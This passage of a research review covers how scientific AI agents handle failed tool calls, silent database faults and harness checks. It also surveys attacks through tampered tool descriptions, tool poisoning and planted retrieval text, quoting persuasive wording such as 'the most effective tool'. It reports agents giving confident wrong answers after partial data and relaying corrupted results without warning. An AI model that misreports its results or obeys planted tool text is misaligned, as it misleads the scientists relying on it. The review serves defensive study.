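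The labels can also help train models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 5.0 per cent of the open-ended questions correctly before training, 53.1 per cent after training on the benchmark's practice questions, and 55.3 per cent when the training also used the error types. The practice and test questions came from the same generated collection, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Adding the error types raised accuracy on questions about causes and mechanisms but lowered it from 36.0 to 31.3 per cent on predictions, where method errors had been most common.

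### What agents do after a failed call

A trace also shows whether an agent corrects itself. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, with a library of 1,780 tools. For each task, the agent saw only the relevant tools, so the results give little evidence about how well agents find a tool in a large library. GPT-5 solved 41.3 per cent of the tasks with tools and 32.3 per cent without.

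Shen and colleagues then examined 6,617 failed tool calls. They looked at the agent's next action after each one and calculated four rates:

| Measure | What it counts | Median across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The agent does something different after a failure | 32.9 |
| Tuning | A retry of the same tool with new inputs succeeds | 6.6 |
| Switching | A move to a different tool or approach succeeds | 15.3 |
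| Loop escape | The agent avoids repeating the identical call and failing again | 35.7 |

An adaptation rate of 32.9 per cent means that the agent sent exactly the same call again after about two-thirds of its failures. When it changed something, switching to a different tool worked more often than changing the inputs, but neither worked often.

The fourth measure adds little to the first. An agent escapes the loop if it changes its action or if the identical call happens to succeed, so

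loop escape = adaptation + P(same call, success | failure)

The two medians differ by only 2.8 points, which suggests that repeating a call unchanged almost never helped. The low loop escape rate is mostly the low adaptation rate counted again, though the paper presents it as a further failure.

Stronger models recovered from mistakes more often. Claude Sonnet 4 followed a mistake with a correct action 40 per cent of the time in steps 2 and 3, 9 per cent in steps 8 and 9, and 63 per cent in steps 10 to 12. Later steps probably contain few mistakes, so the dip in steps 8 and 9 could be chance. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, fell from 29 to 10 per cent and stayed low. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably recover more often.

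Agents can learn to recover from examples. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 11,074 traces of scientific tool use, some of which contained a failed call followed by a corrected one:

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4 |
| Scientific tools, with corrected failures | 30.1 |
| Scientific tools, without failures | 26.6 |
| Everyday tools, such as web search and calendars | 18.5 |

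The gap between training with and without failures is about nine tasks, so it could be due to chance. Training on examples of everyday tools made the model worse at scientific tasks, which is a warning to laboratories that plan to train a model on general examples of tool use.

All four rates, like the recovery rate for whole tasks, are based on reported failures, so they miss errors that produce no message. They also do not show whether an agent invented an answer after a tool broke, which fault tests of scientific tools examine directly.

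### Choosing functions instead of writing code

Limiting what the model can write is one way to reduce method errors. *Reliable Data Science Analysis with Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Tools Orchestration* (Zou, You and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) compares writing analysis code to answering an essay question. Its system, MATO, turns the task into multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions.

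MATO has a library of 223 functions for 16 kinds of data analysis, such as correlation and hypothesis tests. A language model wrote the functions by inventing practice problems and solving them, and each function had to pass checks before it entered the library. When a user supplies a table and a question, MATO works as follows:

1. One agent cleans the table, for example by handling missing values.
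2. A second agent splits the question into smaller tasks and assigns each to one of the 16 kinds.
3. A third agent picks the library function closest in meaning to the task, reads the function's source code and fills in its parameters. If no function is close enough, it writes new code.
4. A fourth agent repairs any step that crashes or produces output in the wrong format.

Zou and colleagues compared MATO with two other systems on a set of data analysis questions. InfiAgent relies on a single agent with instructions in its prompt, and MetaGPT divides the work among several agents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

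| Model | InfiAgent | MetaGPT | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 50.8 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

MATO did best with every model. It helped the weakest, Qwen-Max, most, but the other models had little room to improve. The percentages are consistent with a test of 254 questions, which would make MATO's lead over MetaGPT eight questions with GPT-4.1 and two with GPT-4o. Only the gain for Qwen-Max, about 23 questions, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

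The paper has no ablation, so the gain could come from the function library, the source code, the cleaning step or the repair agent. Zou and colleagues also corrected some of the questions. The questions cover routine statistics on a single table, which is much simpler than the work in the biology studies.

A library of checked functions prevents faulty code, but many of the failures in OmicsBench came from code that ran correctly with the wrong criterion. Someone must still choose the criterion that a checked function uses to rank genes. If the model uses its usual criterion when the analysis needs a different one, the function will return the wrong list without raising an error.

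Reading the source code may help more with settings that a tool's description leaves out. In the ABCA4 example, the wrapper's code would have shown the agent that the wrapper doesn't add a genome version to a ClinVar query that lacks one. The agent would still have needed ClinVar's documentation to learn that such queries default to GRCh37.

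## Audits and fault tests of scientific tools

An agent can call the right tool with the right parameters and still report something false, because the tool returned only part of the data or the result of a different request. A reviewer can see from the trace that an agent queried gnomAD instead of ClinVar, but not that the ClinVar wrapper left out a field. In the second case, the call and result look normal, and the agent gets full marks for tool choice and parameters. To find the fault, someone has to compare the result with another source, such as the database's own website, or break a tool on purpose and watch what the agent does.

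### The ToolUniverse audit

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* takes the first approach with ToolUniverse, the library that raised agents' scores on biology questions in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A call to one of its tools passes through a chain. The agent writes the call, the wrapper turns it into a web request, and the database's programming interface looks up the answer. The reply then travels back the same way. The auditors distinguish seven places where information can get lost:

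| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| A function missing from the interface | KEGG, a database of biological pathways, offers its KEGG Mapper tools only on its website |
| A function only partly available in the interface | AMPSphere's website shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but its interface leaves this out |
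| A function missing from the wrapper | AMPSphere's interface gives overall statistics, but no ToolUniverse tool requests them |
| A wrapper that passes on only part of the reply | The ClinVar wrapper doesn't show which submissions count towards the combined classification |
| Output that the agent can't use | No confirmed case |
| Output that the agent misreads | The agent takes a ChIP-Atlas score for a raw count |

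The ClinVar gap affects questions like the one about ABCA4. An agent that gives every submission equal weight could report a disagreement between laboratories that ClinVar's combined record has already set aside.

The auditors started with 63 databases and similar resources. For each one, a coding agent read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs, looked for places where the website, interface and wrapper did not match, and wrote questions to test each suspected fault. A second agent, running on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the questions with ToolUniverse. The questions specified the database, so this agent had little opportunity to choose the wrong source. A language model judged the runs, and two auditors then checked 15 resources by hand.

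There were 91 confirmed failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 arose in the interface and 25 in the wrapper. The source of three is unknown, and the other 11 arose in the databases themselves or in the agent's reading of the results. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

### A short list and a misread score

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 structures of molecules and cells. According to ToolUniverse's *Emdb Tools*, the EMDB search tool returns up to 10 results by default, and the `rows` parameter can raise this to 1,000.

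Suppose a biologist asks for every ribosome structure and the agent sets `rows` to 1,000. According to a comment in ToolUniverse's source code, the wrapper used to drop this setting silently because it kept only arguments that appeared in its URL template. EMDB would therefore have returned its default number of results. An agent that gets far fewer than the 1,000 structures it allowed for has good reason to think the list is complete, so the high limit made the error harder to spot.

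Even with the setting repaired, the tool would return at most 1,000 structures. If 3,000 matched, the agent would get only 1,000 of them, and the claim "EMDB has 1,000 ribosome structures" would be false. The agent could suspect that the list was incomplete because its length would exactly match the limit in the tool's description. If a wrapper returned the total number of matches with each list, the agent wouldn't have to guess.

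In the other example, the tool returned valid data and the agent misunderstood it. ChIP-Atlas collects experiments that show where proteins bind to DNA. A program called MACS2 finds the peaks, the stretches of DNA where binding looks stronger than the background, and gives each a score:

score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

Here q is the false discovery rate, roughly the expected share of false peaks among all peaks at least as convincing as this one. The agent interpreted a score of 500 as a raw count, but it means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. A peak with a score of 250 has a q of 10⁻²⁵, so an agent that reads the scores as counts would call the peak that scored 500 twice as strong, although the two q values differ by a factor of 10²⁵.

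The score doesn't measure binding strength. MACS3's *narrowPeak format*, the documentation for the program's successor, describes a separate column for that, which compares the signal in the peak with the background. The auditors attribute this failure to the agent because the documentation gives the formula. A wrapper could still have prevented it by giving the formula with the numbers.

### Why 91 out of 198 isn't a failure rate

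Every test case began as a suspected fault, with a question designed to trigger it. The 46 per cent failure rate (91 cases) therefore shows how often the coding agent's suspicions were right, not how often ordinary calls fail. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, failed in 75 per cent of its cases, but that rate depends as much on how many good suspicions the agent drew from its documentation as on how reliable the database is.

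The choice of resources may have raised the figure further. According to one passage of the paper, the auditors selected the 15 resources because they had documented candidate failures, but according to another, the selection was random. Many of the faults also matter only for particular questions. For example, the wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, omits the identifiers that other databases use, which affects a biologist who wants to cross-reference a genome but not one who only wants its name.

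The split between interface and wrapper is also approximate. The auditors give KEGG's missing gene annotation service as an example of a wrapper gap, but they also write that the interface lacks the service, which makes it an interface gap by their own definitions. They classify a field that the wrapper for a microscopy database omits as an agent misreading. The tests found few agent errors, but they were short and mostly used one tool at a time, so this result is weak evidence about long analyses.

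### Breaking the tools on purpose

In a fault test, the experimenter causes the faults and so knows exactly which runs had one. These tests show how often agents go wrong when a tool fails, but not how often tools fail.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents had eight tools, and the experimenters caused nine types of fault, such as a timeout, a locked database or a query that returned only some of its rows. Each task had another route to the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers of 2,100 runs with the correct ones:

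| Fault | Wrong answer stated as fact (%) | Correct (%) | Admitted failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 55.6 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 6.6 | 78.1 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Locked database | 6.1 | 55.3 | 38.6 |
| All nine types | 17.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 |

The share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Kaynar and colleagues call all of these answers fabrications, but some did not involve invented data. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. It had received only half of the rows, added them up correctly, and treated the result as the full total.

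The rate of wrong answers for partial data is probably an underestimate. In 101 of the 324 partial-data runs, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, for example because the query returned a single row. If all the wrong answers came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs would be about 56 per cent.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support this only weakly, since fault type explains 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model 4 per cent. A second experiment is more convincing because they kept the task and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2 per cent of runs after partial data, 19.8 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after a message that the data were unavailable.

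The remedies also worked worst on partial data. An instruction never to invent values reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall but didn't reduce them for partial data, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing. Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for errors and a program checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and confident wrong ones fell to 10.8 per cent, but with partial data confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. A sum of half the rows passes the program's check because it follows from the rows the agent received.

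Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a sharper contrast between visible and hidden failures. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value, and counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for withholding it. With a prompt like those in working products, none of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 per cent were when the tool reported success and the value was blacked out. Kaynar's agents gave some wrong answers even after a clear refusal, possibly because they, unlike Gemini, could look for substitute data elsewhere.

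Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent across all types of failure. This works when the result is visibly unusable, but a plausible, incomplete table gives the model no reason to write "FAILED".

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests in which 14 models were given corrupted results from web search, code and a second model. The agents adopted 68.0 per cent of the corrupted search results. They sometimes questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even wrote the right answer there, but still passed the corrupted version on to the user, usually without a warning.

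### Silent faults in real interfaces

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, looked for such faults in 15 public interfaces that researchers use. They sent each one a correct search with a filter and then the same search with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. For NCBI's gene database, for example, they wrote `organism=human` when the database expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for everything, with a status code that signals success:

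| Database | Count returned | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 |
| GBIF (records of species) | 31,660 | 11,681 |

Some interfaces also ignored a filter whose value had a typo, or returned fewer records per page than the request specified. Eleven of the 15 interfaces had at least one silent fault. As in the ToolUniverse audit, the experimenters were looking for faults, so that figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Unlike the capped EMDB search, each of these requests contained a mistake, and the interfaces were at fault for hiding it.

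Whether an interface reports a mistake depends largely on where its rules are written. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong values to commercial services from 27 companies. All 111 wrong requests produced an error when the schema contained the rule, for example as a list of allowed values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the written description contained it. One service accepts the job level `vp` but returns no results for `vice_president`, just as it would if nobody matched the search.

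In 110 of the 111 cases, the error came from a program that checked requests before they reached the company. The result therefore shows what such a check can do, not that companies with better schemas run better services. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are affiliated with the company that operates the checking program, but their remedy is easy to test. Twelve models had to fill in a department field whose description gave only one example, and all 88 attempts failed. After Li and colleagues added the allowed values to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

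This would only partly help with ABCA4. A list of allowed values for `assembly` would stop an agent from entering a version that the wrapper doesn't recognise, but the agent left the parameter out, and an optional parameter passes the check when it is missing. The schema would have to make `assembly` required.

### Withholding a suspect value

A correct schema can't reveal a fault inside the database's own service. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, tests the results instead. It belongs to the harness, the program that runs an agent's tool calls, and it sends extra queries whose answers must agree. For a count of records that meet conditions A and B, the rule is

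N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A search for tumour samples that passed should return 90, a search for those that did not should return 30, and a search for all tumour samples should return 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, all three searches return 120. The first two counts then don't add up to the third, so the first result can't be trusted. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the search.

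When a request returns a list, the harness checks whether every record meets the filter and whether the list's length matches the reported total. The length check would catch a wrapper that returned the first twenty ClinVar records along with a total of several thousand. If an interface publishes its parameters, the harness rejects requests that use any others. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes.

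When a result fails one of these checks, the harness repeats the request once. If the result fails again, the harness removes the value and returns a message that it could not be verified. The agent may try another query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the checks. After two rejected answers, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

Dip and colleagues measured the effect on their own test services, not on the 15 real interfaces. Seven open models answered 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records while the service silently ignored a filter, capped the total, added one to it or made a similar error. All the figures are percentages of runs:

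| Method | Wrong | Correct | No answer | Correct when nothing was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Second model judges the result, with no extra queries, and can block it | 70.8 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 83.7 |
| Warning from the extra queries | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Same warning, and permission to give no answer | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| SilentGuard | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

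The second row shows that a judge needs the extra queries to tell which counts to block, because a wrong count looks like any other number. The third row shows that evidence alone isn't enough. The agents often mentioned the warning and lowered their stated confidence, but they mostly reported the suspect count anyway. Allowing them to give no answer helped a great deal on average, but the share of runs with wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models.

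Withholding a suspect number works because the agent no longer has it to report. When the harness showed the number but rejected it, 8.8 per cent of answers were wrong. Agents often kept changing the query until one passed, then reported that query's count, which answered a different question.

A gentler approach is to leave the result in place and suggest what to do next. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) attaches a note to a suspicious result, giving the broken rule and the tools that could recover the data. This raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent on ToolMaze, a test of multi-step work with broken tools. The gain disappeared when the note left out the recovery tools. On Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, the same method left 72.2 per cent of answers wrong, mainly because its rules are based on the usual pattern of past results and a wrong count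 rarely breaks them.

### The cost in unanswered questions

SilentGuard gave no answer in 95.8 per cent of the runs with a fault, including most of the 16.4 per cent that unprotected agents got right. Many of those correct answers probably came from one fault type, in which the service ignored the word "not". The original count was usually correct, but the extra queries returned wrong results, so SilentGuard withheld it.

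How much this matters depends on how often tools fail. Dip and colleagues calculated the results for a mix in which a quarter of the tasks had a fault. Their percentages work out as follows for 100 tasks:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

The user gets 23 more unanswered questions, of which about 20 would otherwise have had wrong answers and about 3 correct ones. These figures assume a rate of one quarter, and nobody has measured the real rate for scientific databases. The benefit is smaller for faults that the system wasn't designed for. On six new types, wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, and correct ones fell from 38.9 to 19.0 per cent.

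Dip and colleagues also tried to avoid leaving questions unanswered by having the harness work out the right count from other queries. This gave correct answers in 57.3 per cent of runs with the original faults. With the six new fault types, the harness marked 49 repaired counts as verified even though they were wrong, which makes them more dangerous than ordinary wrong answers.

On real databases, SilentGuard recovered more answers but let more errors through. Agents queried nine of the public interfaces using documentation in which one filter name was wrong. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.3 per cent, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. The agents could recover here because the harness rejected the unknown parameter and listed the allowed ones. That check alone did just as well, with 21.0 per cent wrong, so the arithmetic on counts added nothing in this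 test.

Most of the errors that remained with SilentGuard came from databases that take filters as part of a search string, where a list of allowed parameters helps little. Answers were still wrong 57 per cent of the time for NCBI's gene database, 51 per cent for the literature database Europe PMC and 40 per cent for UniProtKB, all of which a biologist's agent would use often.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also gave wrong counts in 89.4 per cent of faulty runs on the test services, more than any of the open models. SilentGuard reduced this to zero. A plain warning reduced it to 11.3 per cent, but also lowered the model's correct answers on working services from 98.6 to 77.8 per cent.

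Some faults pass every check because the database's answers are consistent with each other. If a search for chromosome 1 also matched chromosomes 10 to 19, the counts with and without the condition would still add up to the total. Missing values can make a correct database fail the test, because a sample with no recorded quality result may appear in neither count. SilentGuard would also have passed the ABCA4 search, because the harness can only test conditions that the agent sends, and the agent never sent the genome version.

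## Tests with tampered tool descriptions and documents

The faults in the audits were accidents, or experimenters caused them by breaking a tool's output. Someone can also steer an agent on purpose by writing the text it uses to choose a tool or data source. Nothing guarantees that a tool's description matches its code, which the model usually can't see. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the Model Context Protocol sets no limits on a description's length or content, and that common agent software passes it to the model unchanged. Retrieved passages also reach the model unchanged. Outdated manuals and confusion between similar tools can cause the same errors, but a person who tampers with the text can choose which error occurs.

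### Advertising a tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025). They tested each edit on 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with the copies in both orders, for a total of 516 trials. Both orders were necessary because position alone had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2 per cent of trials and the second in 13.6 per cent.

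The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model used each copy correctly. A model could call both copies, so the percentages for a pair can add up to more than 100.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited copy | Original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited copy | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An example of use | 47.3 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 29.3 |
| A statement that the tool is maintained | 75.4 | 15.7 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
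| A claim that it is the most effective tool and that models should call it whenever possible | 78.3 | 10.5 | 66.9 | 8.5 |
| Several edits together | 75.6 | 6.2 | 69.6 | 6.2 |

In a wider test of ten models, the reasoning model o4-mini was the easiest to sway. When one of two copies of a tool was described as the most effective, o4-mini used that copy correctly in 87.2 per cent of trials and never used the other correctly.

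These edits hardly changed how often the models completed the request, since both copies did the same job. The experiment shows that wording can decide the choice between equivalent tools, but not that it can outweigh a real difference between two databases. Truthful edits also changed which copy the models chose. The protocol's guidance recommends including usage examples, so a developer who documents one of two similar databases more fully may unintentionally draw agents towards it. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving models a record of how each tool has performed for other agents, but they tested no defence.

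### One planted tool in a large library

In a large library, a planted tool must first reach the shortlist. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, tested this with ToolHijacker, a method that writes a description for one chosen kind of task. It has no access to the agent's library, retriever or model, or to the users' exact wording. They tried seven kinds of task, each worded in 100 ways, on eight models:

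| | MetaTool (199 tools) | ToolBench (9,650 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chose a correct tool before the tampering | 100% | 98.1% |
| Planted tool reached the shortlist of five | 100% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o chose the planted tool | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Range across the eight models | 83–100% | 78–93% |

A library of thousands of legitimate tools gave little protection against a single planted one. In a separate test on one task, Shi, Yuan and colleagues split the planted tool's description into the part that matched users' requests and the part that persuaded the model to choose it. With only the matching part, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it 5 per cent of the time. With only the persuasive part, it reached the shortlist 65 per cent of the time and the model chose it 63 per cent of the time. A defence could therefore target either the shortlisting or the model's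 final choice.

The defences tested against planted tool descriptions did not work well. Two models trained to ignore instructions hidden in data still chose the planted tool in 87 to 99.7 per cent of trials, probably because the planted text read like an ordinary description. The best of three detectors found three of the seven planted descriptions in MetaTool. In ToolBench, it found at most two of seven and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the genuine tools, or roughly 290. Seven planted descriptions are too few to estimate detection rates precisely, and the eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

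### Descriptions that change how other tools are used

In tool poisoning, an attacker plants a tool whose description contains an instruction about a different tool, so the planted tool never has to run. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model settings on 1,348 such cases, written for 45 real tool servers. On average, the agents followed the planted instruction in 36.5 per cent of cases, and o1-mini did so in 72.8 per cent. No model refused in more than 3 per cent of cases.

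The most successful instructions, which worked 46.7 per cent of the time, changed a parameter value in a call the user had requested. In a scientific analysis, the result would look like an ordinary parameter error.

Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the average rate for four Qwen3 models from 15.0 to 44.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Shaikh and Montaruli's results from July 2026 show that this no longer holds in general. They ran 45 scenarios on 18 models in 12 software frameworks for building agents, 9,720 combinations in all. Agents followed the planted instruction in 22.9 per cent of the valid runs, with very large differences between models:

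| Model | Runs in which the agent followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

Claude Sonnet improved greatly from one generation to the next, but Mistral Large got worse, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The scenarios came from published attacks, which some models may have seen in training. Sonnet 5 followed the instruction in ten runs, even though it had already called the text an attack in four of them.

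Newer models may resist attacks that rely on the wording of a tool's description better than other kinds of tampering. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. In some conditions that relied on the description's wording, newer models called the malicious tool 13 to 18 percentage points less often than older models did. When the attack exploited the way tools are registered, newer models still called it 94 to 100 per cent of the time.

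Shaikh and Montaruli measured attempts to steal planted secrets. The low rates for the best models may not apply to scientific choices, because a model that refuses to send a private file to a stranger might still believe a false statement about which database is the most complete.

### What the defences cost

None of the 12 frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for planted instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate than most, 16.6 per cent, because it has a simple check that rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused a genuine tool's name.

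Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. Six of the nine mentioned another tool, for example by advising the agent to use a different file reader. Scientific tools need this kind of advice. The skills.sh description of ClinVar, for instance, points to a second database. A laboratory that removed every flagged sentence could lose advice that keeps the agent from using the wrong source.

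Another approach limits what tool descriptions can influence without changing them. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tampered with about 40 per cent of the tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, and had GPT-4o choose among them. Five existing defences lowered the attacks' success rate, but it stayed fairly high. The agents still completed most of the users' tasks, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

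Their own system, Tool-Guard, checks each call before it runs:

1. It asks whether the call serves the user's request, and whether its parameter values come from the request or an earlier result.
2. If the call fails, it moves that tool into a separate group.
3. The model then plans its next step once for each group, so a description in one group can't affect choices in the other.

Attacks then almost never succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before but used about 1.5 times as many tokens. The check on parameter values might also catch values that an agent invents when no one is attacking. But separating the tools hides useful references between their descriptions, which may matter more in a search across several databases than in everyday tasks.

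### Flaws that changed nothing

A flaw in a description doesn't always change what an agent does. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied accidental flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for a task. They found 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one.

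They then built 49 tasks, each designed to lead an agent to one flaw. Three models tried each task three times with no skill, with the flawed skill and with a version in which only that flaw had been repaired. The scores are the average share of automatic checks that the result passed, and the last two columns count runs out of 147:

| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Flaw led to failure | Agent recovered |
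|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 | 82 |

Agents read the skill in 97 per cent of the 441 runs with a flawed skill, but the flaw led to failure in only 97 runs (22 per cent). In 155 runs, the agent encountered the flaw and still passed the relevant checks. Every model did much better with a flawed skill than with none, and repairing the skill helped less than providing the flawed version had.

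Results varied with the kind of flaw. Documentation that described a feature the code lacked accounted for 41 of the 97 failures, while agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs with a direct contradiction in meaning. A contradiction is probably easier to notice because agents can compare the two statements, whereas there may be no sign that a feature is missing.

The tasks steered agents towards the flaws, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 22 per cent. This reasoning doesn't apply to deliberate tampering, because an attacker can write text that agents are likely to follow. Even so, a scanner's count of suspicious descriptions is a poor estimate of how many results are wrong.

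### False text in a searched collection

A person who can add documents to a searched collection can influence an agent without touching its tools. *ToxicRAG* (2026) identifies two things that must happen: the search has to return the planted text, and the model has to accept its false claim. The chance of success is therefore

P(wrong answer) = P(planted text retrieved) × P(claim accepted, given retrieval)

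In medicine, the second condition can be hard to meet. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies systems that search both medical images and text, cites several studies in which altered medical sources misled clinical reasoning. Most of these studies tailored the false text to a question known in advance, partly because the text had to override what the model had learned about medicine in training. A model would more readily accept a false claim about an obscure variant than one about a common drug. Scientists often use retrieval to look up such obscure facts, so the risk may be greatest where retrieval is most useful.

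The best-known figure comes from tests on general questions. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against planted text, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with only five planted texts per question. Planted text could fill the whole shortlist in a system like CALMS, which gives the model only four or five passages. *ToxicRAG* allows only one planted document per question, which has to compete with genuine passages. It counts a retrieval as successful if any planted document appears, including one written for another question, so its retrieval rates may be too high.

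The same kind of attack can change which tool a model chooses. When Shi, Yuan and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to tool libraries, GPT-4o chose the planted tool in 37 per cent of trials on MetaTool and 80 per cent on ToolBench. *MemMorph* (2026) reports that false records planted in an agent's long-term memory can also change which tool it picks, even with three existing defences in place.

According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data for medical systems already in use. The paper recommends checking where retrieved text came from and isolating the system that processes it. Restricting an agent to vetted sources limits the data it can use, though. The moderated database CIViC, for example, is far smaller than ClinVar.

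### Tests on scientific systems

A search found no experiment that tampered with tool descriptions or documents in a scientific data analysis system and then counted how often it chose the wrong tool or source. The closest is *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in a simulated chemistry workflow where they could search literature, generate structures, predict properties and assess how to make a substance. Across four models, agents released complete procedures for making hazardous substances in 25.6 per cent of runs. With defences in place, the rate was still between 9.2 and 22.5 per cent.

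That figure combines different kinds of attack. In 192 of the 432 cases, the attacker wrote into tool results or the agent's memory. In the rest, the attack came through the user's own messages or led the agent through a chain of tools. The test measures harmful output, so an agent that took a melting point from the wrong database would not count as a failure. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) calls for security tests built for scientific fields, and the choice of data source is a clear gap for them to fill.

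The rates from everyday tools can't replace tests on scientific databases, because what a model already knows about a database such as ClinVar might help it reject a false description or make it trust a familiar name too much. Security checks could also miss the problem. If a false description led an agent to use CIViC, a cancer database, for an inherited eye disease, every call would be legitimate and no private data would leave the system.

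Researchers could test whether tampering misleads an agent by taking questions with a known correct database, changing only one database's description, and running the agent with the original and altered versions. The design could follow Fan and colleagues' comparison of flawed and repaired skills. Counting changes in the chosen database and in the final answer would show how often tampering misleads the agent and how often the agent recovers.
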